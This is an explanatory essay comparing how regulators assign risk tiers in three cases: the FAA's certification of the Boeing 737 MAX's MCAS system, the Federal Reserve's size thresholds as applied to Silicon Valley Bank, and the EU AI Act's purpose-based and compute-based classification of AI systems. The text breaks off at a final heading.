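After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification with some of its own staff. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the reviewers objected to this calculation because they thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for showing that a system was reliable enough.

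They also traced which documents Boeing revised after the redesign. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government, adds another check in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

| Item | After the March 2016 redesign |
|---|---|
| Hazard class for false activation | pilots re-evaluated it in a simulator; no change |
| System safety analysis | no update |
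| Analysis of single and multiple failures | no update |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | no mention of the low-speed function |
| Pilots' operating manual | Boeing removed references to MCAS, with FAA approval |

Boeing therefore did re-rate the function, although the House committee's staff wrote that it had failed to re-evaluate the system. Its simulator tests were flawed because they moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS. A false reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and makes the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. An airline crew would have to recognize the stabilizer's movement amid several alarms that the test pilots did not face.

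The failure analysis had another gap, because Boeing had studied only the worst combination of faults in these sensors, in which one fails and the other gives a false reading. That combination was already rated catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not raise its rating, and Boeing did not update the analysis. But MCAS had made a false reading from just one sensor much more dangerous, and a single fault is far more likely than two at once. Dams already in the top hazard class can likewise become more dangerous without a change in their rating.

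The rules for modified aircraft made such gaps easier to miss. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. When a manufacturer changes an approved design, it has to reassess only the changed parts and whatever they affect. The international reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. The reviewers thought the rule worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with how changes add up or affect one another.

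### Four seconds to react

Boeing's major rating depended on a quick response from the pilots. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to notice a fault and three more to react, and Boeing used the total as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. Under the original limit, the movement would have stopped at 0.6 degrees, after little more than two seconds, however slow the pilot was. After the redesign it could continue for about nine.

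The international reviewers found no studies to support the four seconds. The three-second part goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events they expected.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS was still a high-speed function then, so the major rating may have been too low from the start and become more so as the design changed. At least six internal Boeing documents mentioned the test between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines about it, and Boeing said it had not been required to share those documents.

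One slow response in a simulator may not seem like much, but the rating left almost no room for slow crews. Suppose false activations happened as often as the major class allows, once in 100,000 hours, and a share s of crews lost the aircraft when they did. To keep such crashes within the catastrophic limit,

s ≤ (1/1,000,000,000) ÷ (1/100,000) = 1/10,000.

At most one crew in 10,000 could fail. The accident investigations covered three airline crews who faced the fault. Two lost their aircraft, and the third had help from an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

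### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Chemical plant owners supplied the figures for their ratings, but Boeing's employees also made some of the regulator's decisions. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's staff decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of a design comply with the rules. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, because manufacturers employ many of the available experts. The international reviewers thought extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved.

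The FAA had too few staff to oversee Boeing easily. About 1,500 people worked in the company's delegated organization, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept responsibility for safety-critical areas, including the MCAS safety documents, but later delegated those to Boeing too. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

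Some employees acting for the FAA noticed problems. One asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In 2016, another concern came up after MCAS worked against the pilot's corrections on a test flight. Boeing colleagues discounted it, and the House committee found that the employee had not told the FAA. Boeing's procedures required employees acting for the FAA to try to resolve questions inside the company first. When Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, 39 percent of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

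The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the details were scattered across many documents that went to different groups. Department of Transportation OIG (2020) found that Boeing had early on presented MCAS as a change to an older function, speed trim, and said MCAS would activate only in limited conditions. FAA engineers therefore did not study it closely. The FAA officials who agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know about the redesign, even though Boeing had requested the removal only hours after approving the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

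### The cost of simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots to move from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In a 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

This counts toward C in the under-rating inequality, C > p × F, although the contract concerned training rather than hazard classes. The people who set the training requirements were more likely to notice a function that looked new or dangerous. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to speed trim. They warned in their notes that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee acting for the FAA approved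 the plan.

Another, innocent explanation is that Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker. The House committee accepted that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing had called MCAS new in some material it gave the FAA. Boeing said, truthfully, that its staff had decided to keep using the name MCAS, but according to the notes this applied only inside the company. The financial incentive helps explain why nobody was eager to reopen the question of the hazard class, though it doesn't prove that anyone chose the class to avoid training.

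Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that the manuals were meant to cover what pilots needed to fly the aircraft, rather than the details of each system. His colleague John Hamilton said Boeing now understood that pilots wanted more information and would add it. *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (Polek, 2019) quotes Boeing promising to work with the FAA on the international reviewers' recommendations.

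Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the inspector general agreed they had followed established processes, but found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, acknowledged in May 2019 that MCAS should have been treated as safety-critical. The House committee was the most critical, concluding that the rules themselves needed repair if an aircraft could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

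### Between the two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until an extra pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to switch off the electric motor that moved the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not write in the maintenance log that they had switched off the motor. The next day a different crew took off with the same fault. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

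Boeing had designed an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it was inoperative on more than 80 percent of the MAX fleet, including Lion Air's aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. The alert was not rated safety-critical, which probably made the delay easier to accept.

On November 7, 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to recognize the fault and switch off the motor. This remedy was quick, but it relied on pilots to respond correctly under pressure. The international reviewers cited an earlier case in which a crew failed to follow such instructions. After a 2005 crash, the FAA had told 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a cabin altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector was later on board a major American airline's 737 when the warning sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks.

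In December 2018, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if it wasn't fixed, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months, with a much smaller fleet than the estimate covered. Spread over thirty years or more, 15 crashes would average at least two years apart, so a few more months may have seemed a small risk despite that early crash. The crash was also evidence against the assumptions behind the original rating, which is a reason to leave a wider margin for error in any new estimate.

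According to HSToday, the inspector general found, with some reservations, that the FAA's steps after the crashes were broadly in line with its usual process. The international reviewers suggested changing that process so that, after a fatal crash, the FAA could cut the risk it accepts during repairs to between 10 and 25 percent of the normal level.

On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX gave a false reading shortly after takeoff. The crew apparently switched off the motor, as the new instructions required, but the stabilizer was already pushing the nose down, and turning it back by hand becomes harder as the aircraft speeds up. Judging from flight data, the crew restored the power shortly before the crash, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

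### The redesign and the 2020 law

In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alarms a fault could set off. It recommended the same for other airliners, since their makers might have relied on similar assumptions about pilots. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing those assumptions.

Boeing's new software compares both sensors and lets MCAS act only once each time the nose rises too high. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes an independent team's evaluation of the software for the agency. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and this time it required simulator training. The correction lag from the 2016 redesign was about four years and eight months, although the grounding had ended the danger to passengers after three years. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded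 that Boeing had improperly influenced the new tests of pilots' reaction times.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took up a reform bill in September 2020 (*Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*, 2020). Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. For critical design features, the FAA must itself check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval. The law also lets the FAA fine supervisors who pressure employees acting on the agency's behalf.

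Two rule changes followed in 2024. One requires large manufacturers to run formal systems for finding and managing safety risks. The other updates the rules on system safety assessments, a reform the international reviewers had criticized the FAA for delaying. Both should make it harder to leave an old analysis in place after a design change, but they still depend on someone recognizing that the change matters.

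As of 2026, the FAA still delegates some certification decisions to Boeing employees, even after the reforms. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, questioned whether the FAA could spot the next high-risk problem at Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations, and in 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years. Since September 2025, it has also allowed Boeing to issue some of the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, a job the FAA had taken over in 2019.

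## Silicon Valley Bank: a bank that outgrew its supervisory category

American regulators put banks in tiers mainly by total assets, which banks report every quarter. Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, saw this growth as it happened, whereas the FAA had missed the redesign of MCAS. But the stricter rules for larger banks had long transition periods, and several did not yet apply to the bank when it failed on March 10, 2023.

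### The lines at $50, $100, $250 and $700 billion

Large banks face extra rules on capital, liquidity and stress tests. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Liquidity is the cash and quickly sellable assets a bank needs to pay people who withdraw their money. A stress test estimates what a severe recession would do to a bank's capital.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Fed to set stricter standards for companies that own banks and have at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply the standards from $100 billion. In October 2019 the Fed used this power to create four categories.

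| Category | Total assets | Capital | Liquidity ratio | Fed stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | $100 billion | may ignore most unrealized gains and losses on securities | none for most banks, 70 percent of the full requirement for some | every two years |
| III | $250 billion | adds a minimum ratio of capital to total exposures | 85 or 100 percent of the full requirement | every year |
| II | $700 billion | must count gains and losses on securities available for sale | full requirement | every year |
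| I | the most systemically important banks, whatever their size | adds a surcharge | full requirement | every year |

Other measures can also move a bank into a stricter category. For example, $75 billion of cross-border activity puts a smaller bank in Category II, according to ABA Banking Journal. Lael Brainard was the only Fed governor to vote against the new rules. Deloitte's *Federal Reserve Board finalized tailoring Prudential Standards for foreign banking organizations* quotes her objection that the benefits were too small to justify the added risk to financial stability.

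### When the bank crossed each line

Silicon Valley Bank had about $50 billion in assets at the end of 2017, and its managers had begun talking with examiners about the move to stricter supervision. The 2018 law then raised the threshold for that supervision far above the bank's size. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the managers therefore made no plan to prepare for the stricter standards.

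The bank served technology start-ups and their investors, who deposited huge sums during the boom of 2020 and 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that the bank grew 271 percent from the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, compared with 29 percent for the banking industry.

A bank enters Category IV only when its average assets over four quarters reach $100 billion, so a brief jump doesn't change its tier. When a bank is growing fast, this average lags well behind its current assets. By the time Silicon Valley Bank's average passed $100 billion in June 2021, the bank held about $161 billion. The Federal Reserve described the further delays that followed in its review of the failure.

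| Date | Line crossed or duty begun |
|---|---|
| End of 2017 | assets reach about $50 billion, the old line |
| July 2018 | the Fed raises its line for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion |
| December 2020 | assets pass $100 billion |
| June 2021 | the four-quarter average passes $100 billion |
| January 2022 | monthly liquidity reports and capital planning begin |
| July 2022 | the bank must run its own liquidity stress tests and hold a matching buffer |
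| March 10, 2023 | the bank fails |
| October 2023 | a reduced liquidity ratio would have begun |
| 2024 | the Fed would have run its first stress test of the bank |
| October 2024 | a capital requirement based on that test would have begun |

The bank never reached the $250 billion threshold. The correction lag, counted from December 2020, would have been nearly four years, but the bank failed after 27 months. Under the pre-2018 rules, its first capital plan would have been due in April 2019 and its first Fed stress test in 2020.

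Transition periods give banks the time they need to hire staff, build models and raise capital. But the periods were the same length for every bank, however fast it was growing.

### Two supervisory teams

The Fed has separate supervision programmes for banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets and for larger ones. In the first programme, it used a formula to recommend how many hours examiners should spend on each bank. For Silicon Valley Bank, the recommended total was 4,870 hours in 2019 and 3,920 in 2020, including only 50 hours each year for liquidity. Examiners spent more time than recommended, but their hours still fell from 7,919 to 6,872 while the bank grew. An official told the inspector general that the Fed had developed the formula for banks below $10 billion and never tested it on larger ones.

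The pandemic reduced scrutiny further. The Fed judged the bank low-risk because its customers were not hotels or restaurants, and examiners cancelled five planned examinations in 2020.

In March 2021 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank directly, asked for 12 more staff for a large-bank team. It got approval for half in May and the rest in June, but the team was not complete until August 2022. No bank had moved into the large-bank category since the stricter standards began, and the Federal Reserve had no written guidance for the transition. The Federal Reserve found that its leaders had worried about supervisors applying the large-bank rules too early, which discouraged supervisors from increasing their scrutiny as Silicon Valley Bank neared the threshold.

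One official suggested bringing in large-bank experts once a growing bank reaches $75 billion in assets, but that would have been too late for Silicon Valley Bank. Its assets doubled about every 15 months between 2019 and 2021, and at that rate a bank grows from $75 billion to $100 billion in about six months. Assembling the new team took 17 months from the first request. At that growth rate, recruitment would have had to begin at about $46 billion for the team to be ready at $100 billion. That is close to the threshold Congress abandoned in 2018. Since few banks grow this fast, a trigger based on growth would probably be cheaper than assigning such a team to every bank that reaches $46 billion.

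The regional team's grades also helped delay a downgrade by the large-bank team that replaced it. Examiners grade a bank's condition from 1 (strong) to 5, separately from its tier, and in May 2021 the regional team gave the bank's liquidity a 1. By November the large-bank team had identified six liquidity problems, several of them fundamental. It proposed a lower grade, but officials postponed the decision by six months, partly because the previous grades were so recent. In August 2022 the liquidity grade fell only to 2, which still meant satisfactory.

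The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review. Twenty concerned governance and controls, many of them about information technology, and six concerned liquidity. Only one, from November 2022, dealt with interest rates, the source of the bank's largest losses. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its management problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

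### Losses that total assets did not show

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. As a rough rule,

percentage loss ≈ duration × rise in rates,

where duration measures, in years, how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. The bank's largest group of bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of two percentage points would cut their value by about 12 percent. On $98 billion of bonds, the amount the bank held at the end of 2021, that is a loss of about $12 billion, compared with capital of $15.5 billion a year later. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss off its balance sheet as long as it meant to keep the bonds until they matured. Fed staff later put its total unrealized losses at 110 percent of its capital in the third quarter of 2022.

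About 94 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 percent at other large banks, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on March 9 and asked for another $100 billion on March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

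A bank with the same $212 billion in assets as Silicon Valley Bank, but with insured deposits and short-term bonds, would have been in the same tier with the same transition periods. A measure that examiners commonly used for smaller banks did not reflect this difference either, because it treated most of Silicon Valley Bank's large uninsured deposits as a stable source of funding.

### How the bank would have done under the earlier liquidity rule

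The Fed's review estimated how the bank would have fared if the 2018 law and the 2019 rules had never existed. The main test was the liquidity coverage ratio,

assets the bank can quickly turn into cash ÷ net withdrawals expected in a 30-day crisis,

which had to be at least 100 percent. The bank's ratio would have been about 91 percent in December 2022, a shortfall of $8 billion, and 83 percent in February 2023, a shortfall of $14 billion. It would have been below 100 percent in each of the twelve months the Fed checked, starting in March 2022, with a low of 73 percent that September. Under the reduced version for some Category IV banks, which would have applied from October 2023, it would have passed every month.

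A post on the Jabberwocking blog questioned whether a 9 percent shortfall on a single measure proved much. The December figures imply that the rule allowed for withdrawals of roughly $87 billion in 30 days, but customers tried to take out $142 billion in two days. An extra $14 billion would have covered about a tenth of that, so meeting the old requirement would not have saved the bank once the run had begun.

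The old rule might have helped more by giving warning. The bank would have had to publish its ratio every quarter, and supervisors would have had a clear breach to act on a year before the run. The bank might then have held more cash and fewer long-term bonds.

The old capital rule would have had a smaller effect. It would have made the bank count losses on securities it was prepared to sell, reducing its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still well above the required 7 percent. The larger losses, on bonds it planned to keep, would not have counted.

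Under the pre-2019 rules, the full liquidity requirement would also have applied to Silicon Valley Bank only because of its foreign exposure. Those rules covered banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and the bank had crossed only the second threshold, in 2020. The Fed acknowledged that the bank might have limited its foreign business to avoid the requirement, much as owners of large power plants could divide their control systems to stay under a megawatt threshold.

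### Whether supervision was the real failure

The Fed's review blamed the bank's managers first, then the Fed's own supervisors and the looser rules that followed the 2018 reforms. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, published by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, accepted the criticism of managers and supervisors but not the emphasis on the reforms. It pointed instead to inflation and the Fed's interest rate increases.

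There is good evidence that supervisors could have done more under the existing rules. When the bank had to start running its own liquidity stress tests in July 2022, it failed them repeatedly. This broke a rule that already applied. The Fed's review concluded that supervisors should have demanded immediate action, but they treated the shortfall as an operational problem. Fed analysts warned in June 2022 that the bank was among those with the largest unrealized losses, but the bank's examiners scheduled a full review of interest rate risk for May 2023. All three of the inspector general's findings concerned supervision.

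But the tier determined which team examined the bank and largely how many hours they spent on it. The inspector general found that after the 2018 law, the Fed expected examiners to treat a $95 billion bank much like a $10 billion one. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Better supervisors might have caught the problems under the same thresholds, but the thresholds made supervision harder. The Fed cautioned that a single failure can't show how much each cause contributed.

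Two other large banks, Signature Bank and First Republic, failed that spring. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, neither was in any of the four categories because the stricter standards applied to holding companies and neither bank had one.

### Staying just below a line

A bank near a threshold can also avoid stricter rules by not growing. Suppose that crossing $100 billion in assets costs a bank $50 million a year and that each extra $1 billion of assets earns it $10 million a year. A bank with $99 billion then has to grow past $104 billion to come out ahead. If many banks face similar costs, we would expect many banks just below $100 billion and few just above it. A bank that expects to double in size would cross anyway, so the banks that stay just below the threshold are probably not the ones whose growth is most dangerous.

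The largest banks have a similar incentive at the end of the year, because their capital surcharge depends partly on year-end figures. If a bank cuts some activity by 20 percent in December alone, its year-end figure falls by 20 percent, but its average over twelve month-ends falls by less than 2 percent. In March 2026 the Fed proposed using daily or monthly averages for some of these figures to reduce the incentive to adjust balance sheets at year-end, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Vice Chair for Supervision Outlines Proposals to Recalibrate Bank Capital Framework*. The proposal suggests the Fed takes this incentive seriously, but it doesn't establish how much banks shrink.

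Averaging makes such adjustments less useful, but it also delayed Silicon Valley Bank's move to Category IV. A regulator could get most of the benefit without the delay by using the latest figure to move a bank to a stricter category and the average to move it to a less strict one. Some banks would then move to a stricter category because of a temporary jump in deposits.

### Raising the lines again

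Fixed dollar thresholds become stricter over time because inflation pushes banks over them even if their real size hasn't changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes how a bank can therefore reach a higher tier without becoming any riskier, which is the reverse of Silicon Valley Bank's problem.

In January 2026, Banking Dive reported, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, suggested tying the thresholds to nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current dollars. The trade publication Risk.net calculated in *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* that this would move five banks out of Category III and put two others, Synchrony and Flagstar, below the large-bank line. The $100 billion line would become about $142 billion. Silicon Valley Bank grew from $113 billion to $161 billion in the first half of 2021, so the higher line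 would have delayed its crossing by only a few months. A bank growing at 5 percent a year would take about seven years to grow from $100 billion to $142 billion.

The choice of index depends on what the tier is for. If the tier reflects the damage a failure would do to the economy, tying it to GDP makes sense, since a larger economy can absorb a larger failure. If it reflects how hard a bank is to manage and supervise, inflation is the better guide, because a bank doesn't become simpler when the economy grows. Bowman also suggested that regulators may need more than one measure of size, according to American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks*.

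The Fed's March 2026 capital proposals would index some dollar thresholds to inflation (Federal Reserve, *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). They would also require Category III and IV banks to count most unrealized gains and losses on available-for-sale securities in their capital (Federal Register, *Regulatory Capital Rules*), which would close one of the gaps Silicon Valley Bank's failure exposed. Overall, though, required capital for these banks would fall by 5.2 percent, Banking Dive reported.

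Plans to raise the main thresholds continued through the year. *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) named American Express and Deutsche Bank's American business among the likely beneficiaries. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that in October the Fed was still planning to raise the thresholds while reorganizing its supervision into five regions. On December 1, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* described another idea under consideration, adjusting the fixed-dollar thresholds in the Fed's own rules every five years. That interval is longer than the four years in which Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $50 billion to more than $200 billion.

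## Laws and standards that sort AI systems into tiers

Few AI systems have a measure comparable to Silicon Valley Bank's size, which regulators could find in its quarterly reports. The European Union's AI Act rates most systems by their intended purpose, and only the largest models by how much computing was used to train them. China grades computer systems by the harm a failure could do. American state laws mostly let developers set their own tiers, provided they publish them.

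### Intended purpose and an exemption that providers grant themselves

The AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. The next tier covers high-risk systems, whose providers (the companies that develop and sell them) must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Providers of chatbots mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and the Act imposes almost no duties for most other systems.

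*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, describes two ways an AI system can enter the high-risk tier. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment.

A system on that list stays out of the tier if its provider decides that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for a decision. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to assess things such as their performance or behaviour.

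Suppose a company sells software to personnel departments. The first version converts CVs into a standard layout, which is a narrow procedural task, so the company can exempt it. A later version ranks applicants by predicted job performance, which is profiling, so it is high-risk. A third version only flags CVs that lack a required qualification, and is harder to classify. The company could call this preparatory work, but if recruiters never open the flagged CVs, the software is in effect rejecting those applicants.

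The company has to write down its reasoning before it sells an exempted product, register the product in an EU database and show the reasoning to national authorities if they ask, but nobody has to approve the reasoning. Article 6 also sets no date for repeating the assessment, even though recruiters might read every flagged CV in the first year and none in the third.

The European Commission's *Article 80* lets an authority evaluate a system it suspects is misclassified and order the provider to comply. Providers that misclassified a system to avoid the rules face a fine, while those that made an honest mistake are fined only if they fail to correct it in time.

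For a small company, that may not be much of a deterrent. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a report by the appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, cites a 2021 estimate that compliance would cost a firm with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year. The Act caps a small company's fine for breaking the high-risk rules at 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €10 million would therefore pay at most €300,000. Under the under-rating inequality, C > p × F, the chance of detection p would have to exceed 72 percent for compliance to cost less than the expected fine, even at the lower estimate. At the higher estimate, compliance would cost more than the fine even if detection were certain.

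Here p also has to include the chance of proving that the company meant to avoid the rules, which makes p even smaller. But a company that loses such a case still has to comply, so it has only postponed most of the cost. An authority can also take the product off the market, which might hurt the company far more than the fine.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that included dropping the registration duty for exempted systems. Parliament and the member states kept the duty but shortened the form. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses were due to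 apply.

| Provision | Before the omnibus | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the rules for listed uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Start of the rules for regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| What the register shows about an exemption | the condition, a summary of the grounds and the countries of sale | the condition |

The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the original form, which required "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption. The company with the CV filter can now enter "preparatory task" without explaining why. This probably saves it little work, since it still has to write the full assessment for its own files. The change affects authorities more. Article 80 suggests that they use the database to decide which systems to check, and the summaries would probably have been the best place to spot a doubtful exemption. Officials can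 still request the full assessment, but only from one provider at a time.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the new dates to late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up authorities. It also clarifies that systems already on sale when the rules begin are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly. This exemption covers every later unit of a model if at least one unit was sold before the rules begin.

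The company could therefore sell one copy of its ranking software in November 2027 and ten thousand copies in 2029, and none would have to meet the requirements as long as the design stayed the same. Only changes to the system itself count, not changes in its scale or surroundings. The rule also gives the company a reason to describe each update as minor. Most software needs frequent updates, so an honest company may not keep this protection for long. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

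The omnibus also narrowed the product route. A safety component is now one whose intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. Boeing added MCAS to improve the 737 MAX's handling, so a test based on purpose alone might miss a comparable function in another product. The exception would cover it, provided somebody properly analysed what happens when it fails.

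The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with examples, by February 2, 2026. The Commission published a draft in May and took comments until June 23, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Under the draft, a provider can't avoid the high-risk tier with a disclaimer or a narrow description if customers will realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose, as Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* explains. For the CV filter, how recruiters actually use it would matter more than how the company describes it in sales material.

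### Attempts to classify real systems

Experts have found it hard to apply these rules. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reviewed about 100 systems against the drafts then under negotiation. It rated 18 percent high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, and left the other 40 percent unclassified, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The sample was mostly industrial and mostly German, and the review did not consider the exemption that providers can now grant themselves.

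The appliedAI Institute's newer study covered 628 German AI start-ups. Researchers collected descriptions of 2,451 uses from company websites, had a language model classify them, and had legal experts review the results. They still could not place 69 of the companies (11 percent). That is much less than 40 percent, but the samples and methods were too different for the comparison to show that the law had become clearer.

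In many cases the classification depended on facts that a website doesn't give. One company's software for predicting how batteries will age might be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure, and low-risk elsewhere. Software that plans work shifts may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers and high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. The provider knows more about its product than the researchers did, but may not know how every customer will use it.

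Of the 559 companies that the researchers could classify, 142 (25.4 percent) had at least one high-risk use. The institute contrasts this with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk, and concludes that the estimate does not hold for German start-ups. But the Commission was counting applications, while the institute rated each company by its riskiest one. The companies had 3.9 uses each on average. If a share x of all uses is high-risk, and a company's uses are independent of one another, the share of companies with at least one is

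1 − (1 − x)^3.9.

This equals 25.4 percent when x is about 7 percent, well within the Commission's range. A company's products are probably similar to each other, which would make the real value of x higher. The study also left out the exemption, which some of the 142 companies could use. The Commission's estimate may be too low, but the study is weaker evidence of that than it looks.

Neither study measures how often providers rate their own systems correctly. That would require comparing the providers' ratings with independent ones, as auditors did with the FAA's air traffic systems.

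### A line drawn in computing power

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no single purpose to rate. The EU AI Act has a separate tier for those that carry "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely because of the model's capabilities or number of users. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this tier once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its provider must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties began in August 2025.

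The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the line, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the line, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also place a model below the line in the tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's abilities and number of users. This is better balanced than the FAA's appeals board, which heard only from owners who wanted a lower rating.

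For a worked example, take the usual rule of thumb for training a language model,

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the line. The developer then spends another 2 × 10^24 on training the model to solve problems by trial and error. The Act counts all computing meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer has to notify the Commission. Had it stopped at the first stage, it would have had no such duty.

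A second company might buy access to the finished model and train it further. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, this company counts as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For this model, the threshold is about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. A company that uses 10^22, about a thousandth of the original amount, stays far below the threshold even if the extra training makes the model much better at breaking into computers. The rule spares thousands of small companies from filing paperwork over minor adjustments, but it measures the computing used to make a change, which may have little to do with how dangerous the change is.

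### Whether compute is a good criterion

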